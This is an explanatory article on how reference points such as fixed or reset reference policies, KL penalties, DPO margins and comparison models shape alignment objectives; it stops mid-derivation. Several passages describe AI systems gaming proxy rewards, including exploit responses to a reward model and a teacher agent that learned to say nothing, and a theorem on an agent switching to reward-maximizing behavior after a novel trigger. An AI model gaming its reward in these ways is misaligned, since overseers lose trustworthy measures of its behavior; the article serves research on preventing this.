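# How the choice of reference point shapes alignment objectives that score behavior relatively

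## What it means to score behavior against a reference point

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. In much of this work, developers score a system's behavior, then train the system toward higher scores or use the scores to choose between systems. Some scores are absolute, such as the share of math problems a model answers correctly, but many are relative. A relative score compares behavior with a reference point, which might be the model before training, another model's answer to the same request, or the way the world would have looked had the system done nothing.

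Relative scores are common partly because good absolute ones are scarce. No formula measures the helpfulness of an essay, but most people can say which of two essays they prefer. However, a model's relative score can rise either because the model improved or because the model it is compared with got worse. When the score is only reported, this makes it harder to interpret. When a system trains on the score, a shift in the reference point can change what the system learns to do or have no effect, often depending on details of the arithmetic that look minor.

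### Policies, rewards and checkpoints

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts to receive higher rewards. The rule by which the system acts is its policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method that turned raw language models into assistants, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability for every available action. Lambert's first example is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and a sensible policy gives "on" a probability of 1 below 70°F and 0 otherwise. For a language model, the state is the prompt x, the action is the whole response y, and the policy, written π(y | x), gives the probability of each possible response to that prompt.

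Training changes the policy a little at a time, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. According to *Training checkpoints*, a guide for the machine-learning library TensorFlow, a checkpoint captures the exact value of all the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint doesn't change as training continues, so developers can run it on a new prompt to see how the earlier policy would have answered.

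The designer of a chatbot can't write down the reward the way the designer of a thermostat can, so developers collect human judgments on pairs of responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Its output is a proxy reward, a measurable score that training uses in place of what people want. Lambert warns that even a reward model trained nearly perfectly is at best correlated with how useful the chatbot turns out to be. That correlation is enough for early training to improve the chatbot, but further training moves the policy toward responses that score higher without being more useful. These include long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, and strings of rare word fragments that happen to trigger a quirk in the reward model. True quality then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, which is called overoptimization.

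In ordinary training, researchers can't observe true quality directly, so overoptimization is hard to measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a proxy reward model on its labels, optimized against the proxy, and tracked the gold score throughout. The exact curves may not carry over to human raters, but the set-up shows the mechanism clearly because the gold score is the true one by construction.

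### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Comparing a policy with an earlier one takes a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over all possible responses y, weighted by P(y). It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

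Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, "yes" and "no". A saved checkpoint gives each a probability of 50%. After further training the policy gives "yes" 25% and "no" 75%. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence of the new policy from the checkpoint is

0.25 · log₂(0.25/0.50) + 0.75 · log₂(0.75/0.50) = −0.25 + 0.44 = 0.19 bits.

The online explainer *Bayes' rule & KL divergence* works through the same numbers for a biased coin and gives them a helpful reading. Somebody who watches the flips, unsure whether the coin is fair or biased, gains 0.19 bits of evidence per flip on average. Five flips make about one bit, enough to double the odds on the right answer. For language models, then, the KL divergence says how quickly an observer could tell, from sampled responses alone, that the trained policy is no longer the checkpoint. (Machine-learning code mostly uses natural logarithms,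 which turn 0.19 into 0.13. The figures below use them too.)

Practitioners often say "KL distance", but as Lambert points out, it is not a true distance. One reason is that swapping P and Q changes the result. Let P be the trained policy and Q the checkpoint, which is the usual order in training with human feedback. If the checkpoint gave two responses 50% each and training drops one entirely, the divergence is 0.69. If the checkpoint gave a response 1% and training raises it to 50%, the divergence is 1.61. If the checkpoint gave a response zero probability, any probability the trained policy gives it makes the divergence infinite. A penalty on this divergence is therefore fairly small for abandoning old responses and large for adopting ones that were unlikely before.

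### Four reference points

The reference policy is the model that a policy is penalized for diverging from during training, as measured by KL divergence. Lambert reports that it is usually the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model, which has been fine-tuned on example answers but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, but that it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

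A baseline state is a state of the world, not a model. Designers use it to discourage side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase on its way to the dust. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) sets out a general form in which the agent loses reward in proportion to how far the actual state is from the baseline state. The baseline is commonly the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

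A judge, now often a language model, compares the answers of the model under test with those of a comparison model. Using the same comparison model for every test reduces the number of pairings needed. Among 22 models there are 231 possible pairings, but only 21 if one model serves as the comparison for all the others. Popular benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use this approach, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes.

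The opponent can also be an earlier checkpoint of the system, as in self-play, where a system trains against current or past copies of itself. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that the systems that mastered the video games StarCraft and Dota 2 trained by self-play within a population of players.

### Three questions to ask of any reference point

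These four come from separate literatures, and "baseline" means something different in nearly all of them. The same three questions still apply to each.

A reference point can be fixed, change with the outside world, or change with the system's own behavior. A saved model checkpoint is fixed. The state a room would be in without a robot changes when somebody opens a window, whatever the robot does. If developers keep updating the reference copy from the model in training, the model's current behavior helps set the standard for its later behavior.

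A reference point can cancel out when responses are compared, depending on how it enters the score. Suppose a response's score is its reward r minus a reference value b. If b is the same for every response, it doesn't affect the difference between two scores, because (r₁ − b) − (r₂ − b) = r₁ − r₂. If b varies between responses, as a KL penalty does, it remains in the comparison. It also remains if the score applies a nonlinear function to r − b before averaging or comparing.

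A reference point is always combined with a reward, which sets the direction of change and may or may not be trustworthy. Some rewards come from a check that is hard to fool, such as matching a math answer with the known solution. Others come from a reward model that is reliable only near the responses it was trained on. The same comparison may therefore be paired with a sound reward in one system and a poor proxy in another.

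### How a win rate flattens

The curve that matters most in this field belongs to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. Each competitor i has a strength pᵢ greater than zero, and

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives the form that reward models use:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

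Only the difference between the scores counts. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Replacing the comparison model is another matter. That changes one score in the pair and leaves the other alone, and the model under test slides along an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The formula gives these values for a model that improves by one unit:

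| Lead over the comparison model | Win rate before | Win rate after a one-unit gain | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 |

The improvement is the same in every row, but it raises the win rate from 50% to 73% against an equally strong model and only from 98.2% to 99.3% against a model four units weaker.

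In principle, the flattening destroys no information. Each unit of quality multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7, whether from 1:1 to 2.7:1 or from 55:1 to 148:1, and Xu and colleagues use this to calculate a quality gap from a win rate. In practice, evaluators have a limited number of prompts. On the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark, raising the win rate from 98.2% to 99.3% means losing about 5 times instead of about 13, and much of that difference could be luck. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar problem with real models. They used o3, the strongest of their 22 models, as the comparison model. On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts didn't help rank the rest.

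For a model in training, the flattening of the win-rate curve can instead favor smaller improvements over larger ones. A better answer to any single prompt still has a higher chance of winning, but the problem appears when win rates are averaged across prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common. On the first, the comparison model's answer is exactly as good as the trained model's, and on the second, the comparison model's answer is four units worse. Training could improve the trained model's first answer by one unit or its second by two. The second improvement is twice as large, but it raises the win rate on its prompt by only 1.6 points, while the first raises it by 23, so training for the average win rate favors the first.

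### When there is no single scale

Everything in the table assumes that one number per model captures how good it is. That holds only if preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the judge prefers C to A instead, the preferences are non-transitive and form a cycle. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C) force r(A) > r(C). *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives this as the reason for looking beyond the Bradley-Terry model. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) also proves the converse, that a reward model can represent which response people prefer in each pair as long as those preferences contain no cycles.

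Xu and colleagues distinguish hard failures of transitivity from soft ones. Under Bradley-Terry, quality gaps add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is one unit, so A should beat C by two units, or 88% of the time. The failure is soft if a judge prefers A to C only 60% of the time, since A still ranks above C but wins less often than the model predicts. At 45%, the failure is hard because the judge prefers C to A more often than not.

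*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that preferences can form a cycle when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, a judge might rank three answers A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for brevity and C, A, B for tone, then prefer whichever answer in a pair wins on more attributes. Each ranking is consistent, but A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and tone. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that much of the apparent inconsistency in language models' choices arises this way. If answers are scored relative to a comparison model that gives C, B wins and A loses, even though A beats B directly.

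How often preferences are non-transitive depends a good deal on the judge. Xu and colleagues tested triples of models on the AlpacaEval prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, preferences were non-transitive on 4% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was above 20% throughout. On long-form answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These judges are no longer current, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that, across 20 models, cycles become rarer as capability rises, with a correlation of −0.67 on a set of Quora questions.

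Part of the problem is that judges tend to favor the answer in a certain position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) presented every pair to judges in both orders and kept only the triples in which each pair had the same winner both times. At most 1.7% of those triples formed a cycle. But that filter probably also discards many of the closest contests, where Xu and colleagues found the most non-transitivity with their stronger judge.

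## A penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy

In the standard form of training from human feedback, the reference policy, π_ref, is the model that training starts from, and it stays fixed throughout. For each prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ).

E is the average over responses y drawn from π, r is the proxy reward, and β is the penalty strength, the amount of reward subtracted per unit of KL divergence.

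No computer can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. As Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of the textbook, the code draws a response from the policy, looks up the log probability that each of the two models gives it, and takes the difference. A single response then scores

r(x, y) − β · [ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ].

A response loses points if the policy now produces it more often than the reference policy would, and gains points if less often.

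### The optimum

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. The proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) fixes a prompt and treats the probabilities π(y) as free numbers that must sum to 1, with a Lagrange multiplier λ to enforce the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β · [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0.

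Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all responses. The objective is strictly concave when β is positive, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes, so there is no other optimum.

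The optimum is therefore the reference policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the optimum, because Z(x) cancels the extra factor. A response that the reference policy never gives stays at zero probability however high its reward. Every other response keeps some probability, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses to prove that the penalized optimum can't collapse onto a few responses if the reference policy gives every response some probability. This guarantee is weak, because a response with a probability of one in a billion still satisfies it.

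### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their proxy rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The first is a mediocre answer and the second is a better one. The third exploits a flaw in the reward model and has a true value of 0.

With β = 0.5, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074, and dividing by their sum, 1.219, gives about 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. The exploit is now six times as likely but still rare. Once the policy reaches this optimum, the exploit stays at about 6%, because further training with the same reference policy, reward and β can't improve the objective.

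Other values of β give very different results:

| β | First response | Second response | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, while the true value more than triples and then falls below its starting point. This is a small example of overoptimization. The best β here depends on how wrong the reward model is about the third response, and developers don't know that in advance.

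According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first paper to apply training from human feedback to language models set a target divergence instead of choosing β directly. A controller then adjusted β by up to 2% per step, raising it if the policy had moved too far and lowering it if the policy had not moved far enough. Practitioners have since gone back to a small constant β. Such a controller moves the policy between rows of the table but leaves the reference point unchanged.

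### The reference policy as a prior

The formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a prior probability times the strength of the evidence gives a posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and the optimum as the posterior. In the example, multiplying prior odds of 90 : 9 : 1 by evidence of 1 : 2.72 : 7.39 gives posterior odds of roughly 90 : 24 : 7.

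On this reading, the penalty guards against a faulty reward model and also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single response. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response scores highest, and Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The model would then answer every request for a poem with the same top-scoring poem, which is undesirable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. It describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome instead.

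The Bayesian reading also gives a different way to write the objective:

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing J means moving the policy as close as possible to π*. The reference policy, the reward and β determine this target before training begins. A bad result can therefore come from a wrong target or from training that failed to reach it.

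However, the analogy is little help in judging whether the evidence is reliable, and in the example the evidence favors the exploit most strongly. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers limited guidance on practical choices such as hyperparameters, including β.

### Where the reference policy sits in DPO

The formula for the optimum also works in reverse. Given any policy, one can solve for the reward that would make it optimal:

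r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, uses this to train on human preferences with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Each item of data is a prompt with two responses, y_w, which the rater preferred, and y_l, which the rater rejected. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that preference is σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Substituting the formula for r puts β · log Z(x) into both rewards, where it cancels. That makes the method practical, because nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model. Training then minimizes the average of

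L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] ).

The three-response example confirms this. For the second response against the first, the bracket at the optimum is log(0.20/0.09) − log(0.74/0.90), or 1.0. Multiplying by β = 0.5 recovers the reward gap of 0.5.

Regrouping the terms shows where the reference policy sits. Let Δ be log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x), the policy's margin in favor of the preferred response, and let Δ_ref be the same margin for the reference policy. Then

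L = −log σ( β · (Δ − Δ_ref) ).

The reference policy contributes one number per pair, which stays the same throughout training. It acts as a handicap: DPO scores the policy on how far its margin exceeds the reference margin. (KTO, a related method that learns from ratings of single responses, keeps a reference policy too.)

This handicap can make DPO stop correcting a pair too early, as Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. The size of each pair's update is proportional to σ( −β · (Δ − Δ_ref) ). At the start of training the two margins are equal, so this weight is 0.5 for every pair. The weight shrinks as the policy's margin rises above the reference policy's, even if the policy still ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

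In the paper's worked example, β is 1 and Δ_ref is −3, so the reference policy is about 20 times as likely to give the rejected response as the preferred one. Training has raised the policy's own margin to −1. The policy is still 2.7 times as likely to give the rejected response, but the weight has already fallen to 0.119, compared with 0.73 without the reference term. The paper calls this early drop premature satisfaction. With β at 0.1, a more typical value, the margins would have to be ten times as large to produce the same weights.

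The reference policy often assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the preferred one, which makes the reference margin Δ_ref negative. On the UltraFeedback preference data, Yuan and colleagues found that about 45% of pairs had a negative margin even when they used a stronger, already aligned model as the reference. They replace Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative. In a controlled comparison on Llama-3-8B, this raised the share of evaluation pairs that the model ordered correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. Their headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, also depends on a better reference policy and an extra margin. On the Llama-3 models, the change to Δ_ref accounts for a little over half of the gain.

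Whether DPO is wrong here depends on the preference data. The original objective also lets a strong prior outweigh modest evidence. In the three-response example, the second response earns more reward than the first, yet the optimum assigns the first a probability of 74% and the second 20%. Setting negative margins to zero therefore changes the objective, which helps when the human labels are right and the reference policy is wrong. Yuan and colleagues concede that their method may amplify the error when a label is wrong.

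### How far is too far?

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 study that used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. Its authors trained GPT-3-series policies, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

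best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. Both curves rise and then fall, the first peaking at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

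Larger reward models and more preference data raised the gold scores, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The paper's result on the penalty itself was less encouraging. Changing β didn't change the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence. A larger β only made training settle sooner, which limited how far the policy moved, much as stopping early would. The paper cautions that this result may be sensitive to its training settings.

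Because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, the original DPO paper left open whether it would overoptimize as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it does. With GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted DPO and similar methods with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length, an obvious thing for a model to exploit, didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

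The constants that Gao and colleagues reported in 2022 don't transfer to current models, and there is no single KL divergence at which optimization becomes dangerous. They found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. They also note that a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence.

### Leaving the reference policy out

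A simple identity shows what a policy loses without a reference. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* splits the penalty into two parts:

−KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = H(π) + Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y).

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The second part rewards responses that are likely under the reference policy. Maximum-entropy training keeps the entropy term and drops the second part, which is equivalent to using a reference policy that gives every response the same probability. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, this changes the optimal probabilities from 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06 to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The exploit, which is the third response, becomes the most common because the objective no longer penalizes responses that were unlikely under the original reference policy.

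Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared the two kinds of training on TL;DR, a summarization benchmark. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the models' summaries against reference summaries.

| Model | Training | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | SFT model, no further training | n/a | Wins 30–35% |
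| 1B | KL penalty, well tuned | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Wins about 50–55% |
| 1B | Maximum entropy | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimizes at every entropy setting |
| 1B | Maximum entropy | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Reasonably strong, but so is training with no entropy bonus (about 50%) |
| 2.8B | KL penalty | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Strong |
| 2.8B | Maximum entropy | 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Overoptimizes and never beats the SFT model |

The larger model failed without a reference policy even at a learning rate 20 times lower than the one that worked with a KL penalty. Entropy also rose in the failed runs, so the entropy bonus was rewarding the policy for getting worse. That makes sense for language, where most possible strings of words are nonsense and a policy can easily raise its entropy by producing more of them.

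The KL penalty did not always prevent overoptimization either. Çağatan and Akgün show two penalized runs that differed only in β, and one of them overoptimized. These results also come from small models on a single task.

Leaving out the reference policy works much better when the training data are fixed. SimPO, a relative of DPO, has no reference term and requires the preferred response to outscore the rejected one by a set margin. Çağatan and Akgün prove that it corresponds to maximum-entropy training with an adjustment for length, yet it beat DPO on most measures in the benchmarks of Yuan and colleagues. This may be because the fixed responses keep the policy from drifting and the set margin largely substitutes for Δ_ref, which stayed within a fairly narrow range when Çağatan and Akgün tracked it.

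### Choosing the reference policy

The reference policy is usually the SFT model, partly because it is already available. But the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with reward, so behavior that the reference policy has nearly lost is hard to bring back. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) studies what happens when the reference is a distilled model, a small model trained on a larger one's outputs. Distillation tends to preserve common behavior and drop rare behavior. If the reference policy gives a good but rare response almost no probability, training seldom samples it, and when it does, the penalty outweighs the reward.

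The researchers tested this on artificial data with eight clusters, then on small SmolLM2 language models. Aligning a 360-million-parameter model and then distilling it to 135 million gave higher reward than distilling first and aligning afterwards. In this test, the better reference policy was also the larger model during alignment, so the two effects can't be separated. Aligning first also worked better on the artificial data, where the researchers could control coverage directly.

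A broad reference policy can also hold training back. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with a penalty for moving away from its initial policy, and compared this with replaying correct solutions found earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, where the initial policy was already diverse, a penalty weight (β) of 0.3 gave a diversity score of 0.93, against 0.56 for replay, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts (83% against 80%). On the MathIR task, the same penalty also produced more diversity than replay, but the model solved 21% of problems, against 82% with replay.

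Developers can also use several reference policies at once. Give each reference policy π_i a weight α_i, with the weights summing to 1, and replace the penalty with the weighted sum of the divergences. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact optimum:

π*(y | x) = π₁(y | x)^α₁ · π₂(y | x)^α₂ · … · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The result follows because the weighted sum of log π_i is the log of their weighted geometric mean. Several reference policies therefore act like a single one, and if any of them gives a response zero probability, so does the optimum. Suppose a second reference policy gives the responses in the three-response example probabilities of 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and the two policies have equal weight. The optimum becomes 0.77, 0.22 and 0.006, so the exploit is a tenth as likely as before. A good response that only one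 of the policies gives much probability would become less likely in the same way.

Some developers now use no reference policy. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, a KL penalty to a reference policy was still the most popular form of regularization in training from human feedback. But in *Lecture 10*, Lambert says the penalty has disappeared from the training of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. The developers of GLM-5 removed it so that the model would improve faster, and those of Kimi K3 used neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert's team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and chose to use no penalty (β = 0).

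These systems learn largely from rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization. Reinforcement learning also tends to stay near its starting point without a penalty, because it learns from responses the model already gives. But the checks can still be wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with noisy checks and finds that, without a penalty, the share of bad answers goes to either 0 or 1. Any positive penalty weight β creates a stable point in between, though that point can be close to 1 if β is very small.

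### When the reference policy is an imitation

So far the reference policy has stood for acceptable behavior. In practice it is a model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a policy close to an imitator doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the people being imitated.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence, unlike distance, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator's data can't rule it out, so the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A trained agent that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

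Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts human behavior well. Write a second program that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, then switches to pursuing maximum reward.
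2. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer, so the imitator gives it only somewhat less weight.
3. Past data can't count against the second program, because the two have agreed on everything so far.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore still gives the switch some probability. An agent that makes the switch pays for it once, and afterwards its behavior is close to what the second program predicts.

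If the switch takes 20 extra bits of code, the imitator gives it a weight of about one in a million, and the agent's total penalty for the rest of its existence is limited to about 14 nats. This limit doesn't depend on how much human data the imitator has seen. More data only reduces the number of simple events that could serve as a trigger, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly.

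Another experiment trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral, a language model, played the student and also served as the reference policy. Instead of penalizing divergence from that policy, the experiment strictly capped it at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which Mixtral also predicted more silence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it judged the original model's teaching better 89% of the time.

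A budget of 10 nats allows behavior with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the reference policy. The agent with that budget also moved toward silence, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who behaves this way. With the same budget, silence made up at least as large a share of longer conversations. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over an episode, because the average per word can look small even when the behavior is very different from the reference policy's.

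Cohen and colleagues describe the theory's limits. No real model matches their idealized imitator, and the experiment didn't test whether policies with near-maximal reward are simple, though the full argument needs them to be. The theorem shows that a dangerous policy lies within the budget, but not whether training would find it. Using checkable rewards partly addresses the danger, because a weak constraint matters less when the reward is sound. But this doesn't help with tasks where the reward is a learned proxy, and dropping the penalty there would remove the limited protection it gives.

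Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL penalty and change the reference policy. Their proposed imitator considers every plausible explanation of human behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true explanation is among them, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to actual human behavior. The probabilities may sum to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step toward one, but they are reluctant to rely on it where a catastrophe is possible, because every model in the ensemble could miss the same thing.

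## What updating the reference policy does to the objective

Developers often train language models from human feedback with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the policy with two other models. One is the reference policy, and a penalty for diverging from it limits how far the policy moves in total. The other is the previous policy, a copy saved just before the current batch of training, which limits how far the policy moves in one step. Replacing the previous policy with each batch doesn't change the objective, but updating the reference policy does, and it can remove the penalty altogether.

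### The two reference points in PPO

PPO generates a batch of responses with the previous policy, π_t, scores them, and updates the policy several times on that batch. As the policy moves away from π_t, the batch becomes less representative of what the policy would now write, so PPO limits how much one batch can change it. For each token (a word or word fragment), PPO divides the new policy's probability by that of π_t. A common setting clips this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once training has made a token in a well-scored response 20% more likely, raising its probability further adds nothing to the objective. The updated policy then generates the next batch and replaces π_t in the ratio, so the limit applies to changes from that policy.

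The clip doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many batches. A token that becomes 20% more likely in each of ten batches ends up about six times as likely. The KL penalty discourages this cumulative change because it measures divergence from the same reference policy in every batch.

Some algorithms replace the clip with a KL penalty for moving away from π_t. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) describes this as mirror descent, a general method in which each step improves the objective but is penalized for distance from the current point. When training converges, the policy and π_t are identical and their divergence is zero, so the final policy depends only on the reward and the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

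### Three rules for moving the reference policy

The simplest rule is a reference reset, in which the current policy becomes the new reference policy after a set number of steps. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, trained models that answer questions about images. They used 5,000 easy preference pairs, then 9,000 medium ones and 7,000 hard ones, with a reset after each stage. They reset the reference partly because DPO's updates shrink as the policy's margin rises above the reference margin. A reset makes the margins equal and returns every pair's weight to 0.5, including pairs the policy already orders correctly, so training widens their margins too.

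A moving average shifts the reference policy more gradually. With θ for the policy's parameters and θ_ref for those of the reference policy, the rule is

θ_ref ← η · θ_ref + (1 − η) · θ.

If η is 0.99, each update moves the reference parameters 1% of the way toward the policy.

A mixture combines the original policy, π₀, with the previous one:

π_ref(y | x) = π₀(y | x)^α · π_t(y | x)^(1−α) / C(x),

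where C(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting α to 1 keeps the reference policy fixed, and setting it to 0 resets the reference policy every round.

### Repeated resets make the penalty vanish

Suppose that training solves each round exactly before the reset. The first round ends at the optimum for the original reference policy,

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp( r/β ),

where ∝ means "equal apart from the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1". The second round starts with π₁ as its reference policy, so it ends at

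π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp( r/β ) ∝ π₀ · exp( 2r/β ).

Each further round multiplies by the same factor, and after k rounds

π_k ∝ π₀ · exp( k · r/β ).

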